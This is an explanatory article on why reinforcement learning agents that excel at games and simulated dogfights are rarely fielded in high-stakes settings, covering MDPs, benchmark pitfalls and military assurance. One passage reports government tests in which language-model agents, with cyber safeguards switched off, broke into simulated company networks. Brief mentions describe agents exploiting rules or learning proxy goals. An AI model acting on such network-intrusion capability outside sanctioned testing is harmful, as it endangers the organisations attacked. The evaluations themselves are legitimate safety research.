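# The gap between reinforcement learning agents' benchmark performance and their use in high-stakes settings

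## Reinforcement learning, benchmarks and what it takes to field a system

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward over time. Since the mid-2010s, RL agents have matched or beaten expert humans at Atari video games, Go and StarCraft II, and in 2020 an agent beat an F-16 pilot in simulated air combat at the AlphaDogfight Trials. These are all benchmarks, fixed tasks with a score that researchers use to compare agents with one another or with people. In a high-stakes setting, one wrong action can cause death, serious damage or irreversible loss. Few RL agents are fielded (in routine operational use by their intended users) in such settings.

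Explaining this gap requires terms from the mathematics of RL and from the engineering practice of getting a machine approved for use, two fields that do not overlap much.

### A landing task

Researchers usually write a sequential decision task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

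Take an aircraft that has to land itself. In flight it can be in three states: high, low and lined up with the runway, or low and off to one side. Two further states, landed and crashed, end the task. The agent can descend or climb, with these (illustrative) results:

- Descending from high leaves the aircraft lined up with probability 0.8 and off to one side with probability 0.2.
- Descending when lined up always lands it.
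- Descending when off to one side lands it nine times in ten and crashes it the tenth.
- Climbing always takes it back to high.

Landing earns +1, crashing −1 and every other step 0. Set γ to 0.9.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from one run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An aircraft that descends twice and lands collects 0 and then 1, so G = 0.9. One that ends up off to one side, climbs, and then lands cleanly collects its 1 two steps later, so G = 0.9³ = 0.729. Chance decides which run occurs, so the agent's goal is the expected return. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, give the standard form:

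J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here π is the policy, the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

Suppose two policies both descend when the aircraft is high or lined up, but differ when it is low and off to one side. In that state, the cautious policy climbs and tries again, while the bold policy descends anyway. Under the bold policy, that state is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so starting from high is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.864. Under the cautious policy, the value V of starting from high satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9V), which gives 0.859. The bold policy scores slightly higher even though it crashes on one approach in fifty and the cautious policy never crashes.

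An RL algorithm that worked perfectly on this task would therefore produce the bold policy. The designer could make the cautious policy optimal instead by setting a crash penalty heavier than about −1.27. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would have the same effect with the penalty unchanged, because going round again would then barely reduce the return. The off-to-one-side state would be worth 0.975 under the cautious policy, compared with 0.8 for descending. The choice of discount can therefore decide whether aircraft crash in this example. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount as an assumption that the task has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, and leaves its choice to the designer, like the choice of reward.

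With five states and known probabilities, one can calculate the best policy directly, without RL. RL becomes useful when the probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list. The agent then tries actions, observes the returns that follow, and moves its estimates of value part of the way towards them (other methods adjust the policy directly). A neural network replaces the table of states. Early in training the agent crashes often, which is the main reason to train it in a simulator. Real agents rarely see the true state. A camera in fog may not show whether the aircraft is lined up, so the agent has to infer this from a history of imperfect observations. Murphy calls the exact solution of this partially observed version "wildly intractable", so practical systems use approximate solutions.

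In a task with an opponent, the result of each action also depends on what the opponent does, which can change. An example is a second aircraft that is trying to land on the same runway when only the first to land scores. Self-play provides an opponent to train against. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to freeze one side's policy while the other adapts to it, and then swap the roles.

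A known weakness of self-play is that the agent can overfit to a single opponent. An agent that meets only cautious copies of itself may learn that boldness gets it down first, but never learn how to respond to a bold opponent. It can also forget how to beat versions it used to beat. Fictitious self-play trains the agent against all its past versions. Many of those are too weak or too strong to teach it much, so a prioritised variant picks the more challenging ones more often, though every opponent is still a version of the agent itself.

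### Written rules, learned perception and learned policies

Most of the AI that armed forces are known to use is not reinforcement learning. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, cites the basic autonomy that guides drones in Ukraine and the reported Israeli use of AI for targeting in Gaza. Systems can do much of this work by recognising things and following set procedures, without an agent that has learned what to do by trial and error.

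On the landing task, a hand-written rule might be "if more than ten metres off the centreline, climb". An engineer can read that rule, dispute the ten metres and change it. With learned perception, a network would classify the camera image as "lined up" or "off to one side", and the written rule would then determine the action. A learned policy would choose the action itself, and any such threshold would be somewhere in its weights. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) found in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that modular systems, with separate components for perception and planning, were more common in industry and government vehicles than networks that go straight from sensors to steering. One attraction of modular systems is that people can tell what each component is responsible for.

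Engineers can test an image recogniser on a fixed set of labelled pictures because its answers don't affect which pictures come next. Even then, Ellis and colleagues warn, a good score breeds overconfidence if future data look different. A reinforcement learning policy's actions change which situations come next, so two slightly different policies meet different situations and no fixed set covers both. Xu and colleagues call the resulting trust problems "orders of magnitude more complicated" than those of traditional machine learning. The size of that gap is hard to measure, but their reason is sound: observations, actions, dynamics and rewards can each go wrong, in training or in use.

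People can also easily misread what a policy has learned. Ellis and colleagues give the example of an agent that appears to have learned to reach the goal square on a grid but has actually learned to reach a green square, and the goal happened to be green.

### From a score to routine use

Between a benchmark score and a fielded system lie several stages, each with its own demands for evidence.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence usually demanded |
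| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | The agent trains and acts in a model of the task | Scores over many runs, and grounds for trusting the simulator |
| Hardware in the laboratory | The policy runs on real computers, sensors or machines in controlled conditions | Timing, response to noise and faults, agreement with the simulator |
| Supervised trial | The system acts in real conditions while a safety pilot or operator stands ready to take over | Performance inside set limits, with a record of every takeover |
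| Certification | An authority reviews the evidence | A complete argument that the risks are acceptable for a stated use |
| Fielding | Ordinary users rely on the system | Monitoring, incident reports, new tests after changes |

Most benchmark results belong in the top row, and even there they are often weak evidence. Murphy notes that results of RL experiments can vary so much from run to run that it is hard to draw valid conclusions. Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, observe that current benchmarks tend to be idealised and stationary, and to give the agent all the information it needs. On the more realistic tasks they built, standard RL algorithms were competitive with rule-based methods, a respectable result but far from superhuman. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, adds that a field that rewards performance risks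 overfitting to its benchmarks. He wants researchers to state more precisely how each benchmark maps onto the underlying mathematics.

A Go simulator reproduces the game exactly, but an aircraft simulator is a model of flight and can be wrong. Suppose the true chance of a crash when descending from off to one side is 0.3, but the simulator used 0.1. The bold policy then crashes on 6% of real approaches instead of 2%, and its simulated score doesn't reflect the difference. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) treats this problem as training in one MDP and deploying in another, with possible mismatches in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Because simulations can be wrong in this way, the US Department of Defense requires its organisations to accredit a simulation for a specific intended use before they base decisions on it.

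Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) proposed a scale of real-world success for robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. Level 0 is simulation only, level 1 is limited laboratory conditions, level 2 is diverse laboratory conditions, level 3 is confined real-world operation, level 4 is diverse real-world operation, and level 5 is a commercial product. They had to grade partly by judgement because many papers described only one real-world trial. The scale has no level for certification, which matters more for an aircraft than for a walking robot.

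Military programmes divide the path to fielding into different stages. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists contractor testing, developmental testing, operational testing and testing after acceptance. It describes a shift from running these in sequence to overlapping them, so that testers can influence a design while it is still cheap to change. Weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input need two additional senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Changes made after approval require new checks that critical safety features still work.

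### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

People outside safety engineering tend to use these four words interchangeably. They name different things, and a system can have one without the others.

Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, by proof, analysis or test. If the requirement for the landing agent is at most one crash in 100,000 approaches, the bold policy crashes 2,000 times as often as allowed, even though it is the best possible policy for its reward. This can happen because enough quick landings make up for a crash in the reward, while the requirement limits crashes no matter how good the other landings are.

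Validation shows that the stated requirements are the right ones for the real task. An agent could satisfy the crash limit in every test and still land on a runway with a truck parked on it, because the requirements didn't cover vehicles on the runway. The Department of Defense ties validation to the user's operational need, "in the most realistic environment achievable". Machine-learning researchers use the word much more narrowly, for a check on data held back from training, which causes confusion between the two groups.

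Assurance is all the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and its partners, defines it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk, within a defined scope and throughout its life. An assurance case is the structured argument that sets out those grounds. The definition allows for some remaining risk, and it applies only within the defined scope. A case for the landing agent, for example, might cover only dry runways in daylight.

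Certification is an authority's formal decision to accept that evidence and permit the use. It depends on human judgment, so two authorities could decide differently on the same evidence.

The evidence is hard to assemble for learned policies. Kapusta and colleagues point out that small changes to a neural network's input can change its output chaotically, that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour, and that nobody can test every condition. If an agent keeps learning after approval, the evidence describes an earlier version of it.

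### Strong scores, few fielded systems

In a 2024 survey, Tang and colleagues found that the most notable milestones of deep RL (RL with neural networks) had come in games and simulation. Four-legged robots were the clearest exception. Several companies had reported building RL into the walking controllers of robots for industrial inspection, delivery and rescue. In city driving, RL remained in simulation or strictly confined field tests. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most RL studies of connected physical systems, such as building controls and traffic networks, still take place in simulation, and attributes this to the size and cost of the equipment and the danger of failures. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) names two further obstacles: agents often cannot gather enough experience in use to learn from it alone, and the setting can change so much that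 the designers have to rework the algorithm.

None of this shows what the main obstacle is. The agents may be worse at the real task than their scores suggest, or they may already be good enough but developers can't yet show it in a way that a certifying authority would accept.

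## Where learning agents have matched or beaten human experts

Between 2015 and 2021, RL agents matched or beat strong human players at Atari games, Go, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and the racing game Gran Turismo. Researchers have since moved on to faster training and other tasks, but these results remain the usual evidence that RL can produce expert decision-makers. The strength of that evidence depends on who the human opponents were and what each side could see and do.

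### Atari and the human-normalised score

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind showed, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, that one algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), could learn 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. It learned from the screen image and the score, with the same settings for every game. For each joystick action, a neural network estimates the return from taking that action now and playing well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, then moves the estimate towards what happened.

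Training a network this way tends to be unstable. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) credits DQN's success mainly to two practical fixes. First, the agent stores its experience and trains on samples of it, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from in order. Second, a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally supplies the targets, which stops the estimates from oscillating. After about 38 days' worth of play on each game, DQN passed 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours.

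Different games count points in different units, so researchers convert the results to a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the human-normalized scale, random play gets 0% and the human baseline gets 100%. In the game Skiing, for example, random play scores −17,098 and the human baseline is −4,337, so an agent that scored −10,000 would get 7,098 / 12,761, or 56%. The best possible score is −3,272, so no agent can get more than about 108% at Skiing.

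Other games allow much higher scores, which distorts averages. MuZero, a DeepMind agent from 2019, scored 27,469% at Beam Rider. An agent that matched that score and played the other 56 games in the usual set at random would still average 482%.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, reported the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. On the usual averages it was worse than MuZero:

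| Human-normalised results on 57 games | MuZero | Agent57 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Mean, counting no game above 100% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Games above the human baseline | 51 | 57 |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 117% |

MuZero did no better than random play at Venture, but its mean and median scores across games don't show this. Anyone choosing an agent for a high-stakes setting would care most about its worst result.

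Agent57 learned a family of 32 policies. Some were rewarded only for the game score, while others also earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A separate selector tracked the policies' scores and used the better ones more often. The policies also had different discounts, from 0.99 to 0.9999. Skiing needed the high end because its only reward comes at the end of the run and is reduced by missed gates, even those near the top. Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to pass it at Skiing, or about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames per second.

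The human baseline was also low. Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the usual scale. When they rescaled the results so that the world record counted as 100%, Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of 4.2% and beat the record in two games.

Some of the test conditions had helped the agents. The emulator always responded identically to the same actions, so an agent could memorize a sequence. Many agents also received a signal when they lost a life, and had only the buttons that did something in that game. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed these advantages, Rainbow's median fell to 2.6%. Most evaluations also put agents at a disadvantage by stopping after 30 minutes, while the record holders had played for hours, but removing the time limit raised the median only to 2.8%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement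 Learning in Atari* (2021) repeated the objection after Agent57, arguing that agents were far from superhuman compared with world records.

Later work mostly reduced the amount of training agents needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent based on Agent57 that passed the human baseline with about a two-hundredth of the experience Agent57 needed. After 200 million frames, MEME scored higher at Asterix than Agent57 had after 90 billion, but its score at Alien was only about a sixth of Agent57's. Its results could also vary widely between runs. At Bank Heist, its average score after a billion frames was about 88,000, plus or minus 105,000.

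An average can still mislead in this second way, by hiding bad runs on a single task. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) tests algorithms on tasks with a known best solution, so it can measure how far each run falls short. For several algorithms, some runs were orders of magnitude further from the optimum than others, and the mean scores barely reflected this.

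### Go

Go has simple, exact rules and no hidden information, but too many positions to search exhaustively. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, described AlphaGo. The team first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions. The network then improved through self-play, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a position. During a match, the program used both networks to guide its search through possible sequences of moves.

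AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Unlike most matches in this section, these used the full game, and both players could see the whole board. Five games are a small sample, since a player only as strong as Lee would win at least four of them about 19% of the time.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without using any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero (2018) extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules. It won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program. Researchers have since found ways to defeat superhuman Go programs, but no human has matched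 them in ordinary play.

Because a Go simulator is exact, these programs could also use one to look ahead during a match. A pilot has no exact simulator of the next thirty seconds of a real flight. MuZero partly removed the need for such a simulator by learning its own model of each game.

### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players build bases and command armies in real time, and can see what the opponent is doing only within range of their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from expert replays. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of replays in the hundreds of thousands. AlphaStar then trained in a league of agents, some of which were there to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind used the league because plain self-play tends to overfit to a single opponent.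 DeepMind said that each of the early agents had experienced up to 200 years of play.

AlphaStar's success may have depended partly on its interface. It won all ten of its private games against two professionals while seeing every visible part of the map at once. In a live match in January 2019, one of those professionals beat a new version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. The camera may not explain the loss, because this was only one game and the new version had trained for less time.

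The final version of AlphaStar used the camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reported that it played anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is a stronger result than the ten private wins because the conditions were closer to human ones and the opponents were more varied, although it doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the very best players. A later agent, StarCraft Commander, reached a similar level with a third of the parameters and about a sixth of the training time. Goecks and colleagues, who worked mainly at the US Army's research laboratory, have since adapted the game to train an "artificial commander" for a simulated brigade.

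### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five play for about 45 minutes with much of the map hidden. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of OpenAI Five, a team of five copies of one network. It played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. Its reward counted wins and events such as deaths and resources collected, minus the other team's reward. OpenAI (2019) estimated that it played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months.

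After losing to professionals in 2018, OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. By itself this is weak evidence of superiority, because an equally skilled team would win both games a quarter of the time. OpenAI then opened the agent to the public for four days, partly to find out whether unusual tactics could beat it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

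The conditions favoured the agent in several ways:

- The game normally offers 117 characters, or "heroes". These matches used 17.
- The developers left out items that let a player control several units at once.
- Hand-written scripts, rather than the learned policy, decided which items to buy and in what order.
- The agent received about 16,000 values describing the game at every step, while people have to click around the map to find the same information.
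- It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, against roughly 250 for a typical person responding to something they see.

Berner and colleagues do not believe that the difference in how the two sides received information gave the agent a significant advantage. They may be right, but the restriction on heroes is a stronger objection. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but when time ran out the agent had reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the added ones. The agent therefore beat OG at a reduced version of the game. OpenAI retired it from competition in April 2019, then used about a fifth of the computing power to train a new agent, which beat the original in over 98% of games.

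### Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo is the closest of these games to controlling a physical machine, because it simulates tyre grip, weight and air resistance. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), by Wurman and colleagues at Sony, describes an agent called GT Sophy. GT Sophy trained on many PlayStation 4 consoles at once, receiving rewards for progress along the track and penalties for leaving the course or causing collisions. The developers also set up specific situations for it to practise, such as overtaking in another car's slipstream. It beat most human lap times within a day or two and kept improving for more than a week, reaching a total of about 45,000 driving hours.

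In July 2021, GT Sophy was faster than leading human drivers when racing alone, but a team of four of those drivers beat four copies of the agent 86 points to 70 in head-to-head races. The developers changed its training, and it won the October rematch 104–52. Lap time is easy to score, but racing also involves judging what counts as a fair pass and who caused a collision, which was harder to express as a reward.

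GT Sophy received exact positions and speeds as numbers, along with a map of the track ahead, while human drivers had to judge these from the screen. But it could adjust its controls only ten times a second, less often than a person could. Sony added a version to Gran Turismo 7 in 2023, so ordinary players now race against it. GT Sophy is therefore loosely in real-world use, but in a game where crashes cause no real harm.

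### Language-model agents and simulated networks

More recent agents often start from a large language model, which first learns to predict text. Developers then use RL to make the model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. With access to a computer's tools, the model can carry out long tasks on its own. These agents' achievements can't be credited to RL alone, because it is only part of their training.

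In cyber security, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds simulated company networks to test whether an agent can break in and take control. Taking over one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that human experts would need 20 hours. The network had weak defences and a deliberately planted way in.

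The institute's next test, Zero Energy, was much harder. It simulated a company network with stronger security and no planted route, and took five months to build. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

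Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The extra access didn't include login credentials, but it put them roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would be. The lack of internet access, however, made the task harder. The network was smaller than most real ones, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

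The test also didn't pit the models against people. Some reports compared the fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the five months it took to build the network, but as Thesis9 notes, that compares passing a test with making one. The result still shows fast progress on long, open-ended technical work. The models had to find a route that nobody had planned, and the institute had expected the test to remain difficult for some time.

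### When the test set adds nothing

Atari agents train and take their test on the same games. Benchmarks for language models are supposed to be stricter, with one set of problems for training and another for testing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked whether this separation still tells us much. They trained one copy of a model by RL on a benchmark's training set and another directly on its test set, then gave both the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is the difference between their scores, as a share of the second copy's score:

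gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger of the two main models scored 91.87% after RL on the test set and 91.72% after RL on the training set, a gap of 0.16% relative to the first score. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap was never more than about 1%. When the models were trained to imitate worked solutions instead, it was between about 5% and 36%.

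A tiny gap could be good news, because it would be expected if the model learned a general skill from RL and memorised nothing. It could also mean that the test problems are so similar to the training problems that seeing the test problems in advance doesn't help. Or RL may have changed the model too little for the choice of problems to matter. That is plausible for one mathematics benchmark, where training raised the smaller model's score by only about two points. It is a poor explanation for HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions, where the larger model rose from 52% to 75% and the gap was still only half a percent.

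To tell the first two explanations apart, Chen and colleagues trained models on a narrow cluster of problems and tested them on sets at increasing distance from it. The larger model gained 7.25 percentage points on the nearest set and lost 2.5 on the furthest. Each set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two answers and is weak evidence, but the steady decline across the sets in between is more convincing. In another test, they changed a rule of mathematics, such as the order of operations, and told the model to use the new rule. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%.

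The main experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and most of the problems were mathematical. They can't establish how a frontier model would behave on an unfamiliar network, let alone how an RL pilot would behave in unfamiliar weather. But they show that a model can score well on unseen problems and still do poorly on slightly different kinds of problems.

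### What these tasks have in common

These tasks and the simulated dogfights at the AlphaDogfight Trials all have a clear score, a simulator that can produce large amounts of experience, and almost no consequences for failure.

The score is clearest in Go, where only winning matters. In Dota 2 the developers had to add intermediate rewards before training worked well, though winning remained the final test. Goecks and colleagues cite earlier research on military planning which concluded that real tasks differ from games mostly because games have fixed rules, and that agents regularly exploit those rules. Even a modest rule change can require extra work. OpenAI Five's developers switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG, and could do so only because they had built tools for transferring a trained network to a changed game.

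A simulator doesn't have to run faster than real time if many copies can run at once. OpenAI's training games ran at about half normal speed, but so many ran at once that the agent gained about 250 years of experience a day. To train a military commander, Goecks and colleagues wanted a simulator that connected directly to the learning program, ran faster than real time, ran in many copies, varied its conditions, and represented terrain, communications and weapons realistically. They couldn't find one that did all of this, so they adapted StarCraft II and a military simulator.

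Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel. That condition is hard to meet for many real tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of experience its agent needed could be impractical outside a simulation.

These agents learn largely from their mistakes, so it matters that their failures do little harm. In the landing example, one in ten descents that start off to one side ends in a crash. An agent would need around 225 such descents in real flights to estimate that risk to within about two percentage points, and would destroy 22 or 23 aircraft in the process.

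## Air combat agents, from simulated dogfights to fighter aircraft

Since 2019, developers have taken RL agents from simulated dogfights to practice engagements in real fighters, and they have published enough for outsiders to follow most of the steps.

The best-documented work began at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme aimed to build trust in autonomous aircraft, starting with dogfighting, which is close combat within visual range. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) write in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* that DARPA chose dogfighting because pilots have to master its basic manoeuvres before others trust them as wingmen. DARPA planned to test agents in simulation, then on small drones, then on full-size aircraft. It first organised the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether an agent could learn to dogfight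 at all.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA chose eight teams, including Lockheed Martin, a university research institute and several small companies. Their methods ranged from hand-written rules to networks that learned everything from scratch. There was no prize money. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the events from the perspective of the organisers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). In November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought agents that APL had built. The teams then fought one another in an online scrimmage in May 2020 and a three-day final that August, which APL broadcast live.

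Every team used the same F-16 simulator, built around JSBSim, an open-source model of how an aircraft responds to its controls. An agent moved the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second, so it had to fly the aircraft as well as choose tactics. Much of the earlier research on learned air combat had used simpler simulators or let agents pick from ready-made manoeuvres.

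APL's practice opponents became harder in stages. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. Scripted opponents had a set response to each state of the fight they could detect, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The hardest, AlphaMav0, learned by prioritised self-play against a pool of its past versions, and APL added a new copy to the pool each time it won often enough.

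The simulator gave a true score only at the end of a fight, which made it hard for an agent to learn which of several thousand control movements mattered. One remedy is reward shaping, in which the developer adds rewards for signs of progress, such as getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping tends to encourage unintended behaviour. It also limits what the agent can discover, because the developer has supplied part of the answer. APL preferred a curriculum, in which the agent started with easier scenarios and moved a step closer to the full task each time it reached the required share of wins.

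### Scoring without shooting

Nobody fired a simulated bullet in these fights. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a two-degree cone projecting from its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

Both aircraft started with a health of 1, and one that reached zero lost.

| Distance | Damage per second | Time to destroy an undamaged opponent |
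| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 feet | 1.0 | 1 second |
| 1,000 feet | 0.8 | 1.25 seconds |
| 2,000 feet | 0.4 | 2.5 seconds |
| 2,500 feet | 0.2 | 5 seconds |

An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet of altitude. A fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

This rule made head-on passes very valuable. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, closing at v feet per second, and one keeps the other in its cone all the way from 3,000 feet to 500. Adding up the damage over the pass gives:

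total damage = (1/v) × ∫ (3,000 − d) / 2,500 dd, from d = 500 to d = 3,000

= 1,250 / v

If two aircraft fly head-on at about 370 knots each, they close at 1,250 feet per second, and an agent that holds its aim throughout a two-second pass does exactly enough damage to destroy its opponent. It can therefore win without having to win a turning fight.

Keeping an opponent inside the cone is hard because, at 1,000 feet, the cone is only about 35 feet across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. But the simulator removed much of the difficulty by giving each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, without sensor noise, so the agents didn't have to search for the other aircraft. They also didn't have to ration ammunition or aim ahead to allow for a bullet's travel time, because pointing the nose at the opponent was enough.

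### The final and the human pilot

The last day of the final was a knockout between the top four teams, with 20 fights in each match. Heron Systems, which was not one of the Pentagon's traditional suppliers, beat Aurora 17–2 and then Lockheed Martin 16–4 to win the tournament. Its agent then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the US Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course.

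Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset. APL had worked with current and former pilots on a display meant to match the information the agents received. A marker pointed towards the other aircraft when it was out of view, and his whole view flashed red when he took damage. The display reduced the agents' information advantage, although a person still has to read a display while flying.

Heron's agent won mainly through quick, accurate attacks as the aircraft first met. Banger began with roughly standard F-16 tactics. In the fifth fight he survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, and lasted longer before losing. He may have been starting to learn how to counter the agent, but the match ended after that fight.

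Pope and colleagues report that four agents beat the pilot, including Lockheed Martin's, which won 5–0 as Heron's did, so the result was not peculiar to one agent. The multiple wins also suggest that the simulator may have helped the agents, since it gave all four the same perfect information.

The organisers, DeMay and colleagues, concluded that the top teams could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". They added that technical and cultural challenges remained before the technology would be ready. Anyone can watch the fights online, so the scores are not in doubt. They show that an agent could learn to control a realistic model of an F-16 precisely enough to win under this scoring rule, but not that it could find an opponent with a radar or hit one with a gun.

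### How the runner-up worked

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had two layers. The lower layer contained three policies, each of which could fly a whole fight alone but in a different style. The upper layer was a selector, a fourth network that chose which of the three was in control.

The three lower policies received the same information and had the same network design. Their differences came from their rewards and the starting positions in their training fights.

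| Policy | Main reward | Start of training fights | Resulting behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there | A wide range of positions and speeds | Seeks a position from which the opponent can hardly escape |
| Aggressive shooter | Hits, worth more at close range | One aircraft already in the other's cone | Attacks head-on and from the side, and exposes itself to counterattack |
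| Conservative shooter | Hits, worth the same near or far | One aircraft already in the other's cone | Holds a scoring position even when each hit does little damage |

The control-zone policy's reward, an example of reward shaping, was the sum of six parts that the team designed with advice from retired fighter pilots. The policy gained reward for pointing at the opponent from behind, closing in during a pursuit and hitting the opponent. It lost reward for taking hits, flying too low and coming so close that it would overshoot.

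All four networks learned with an algorithm called soft actor-critic. DQN, the Atari agent, could compare every joystick action, but an aircraft's stick and throttle can take any of a continuous range of positions, so an agent can't list them all. Soft actor-critic divides the work between two kinds of network. The actor chooses the action, and the critic estimates the return that will follow from it. Training repeats four steps:

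1. The actor flies, and the program stores each situation, action, reward and next situation. PHANG-MAN's store held 5 million steps, or about 28 hours of flying.
2. The program draws a batch of 256 stored steps.
3. It moves the critic's estimate for each action towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next situation.
4. It adjusts the actor so that actions the critic rates highly become more likely.

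The "soft" part is an extra reward for variety. The agent maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π) ) ]

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices in a given situation, and α sets how much that variety is worth. If two manoeuvres look equally good, the agent keeps trying both instead of settling on one early. The algorithm adjusts α during training to keep the variety near a chosen level.

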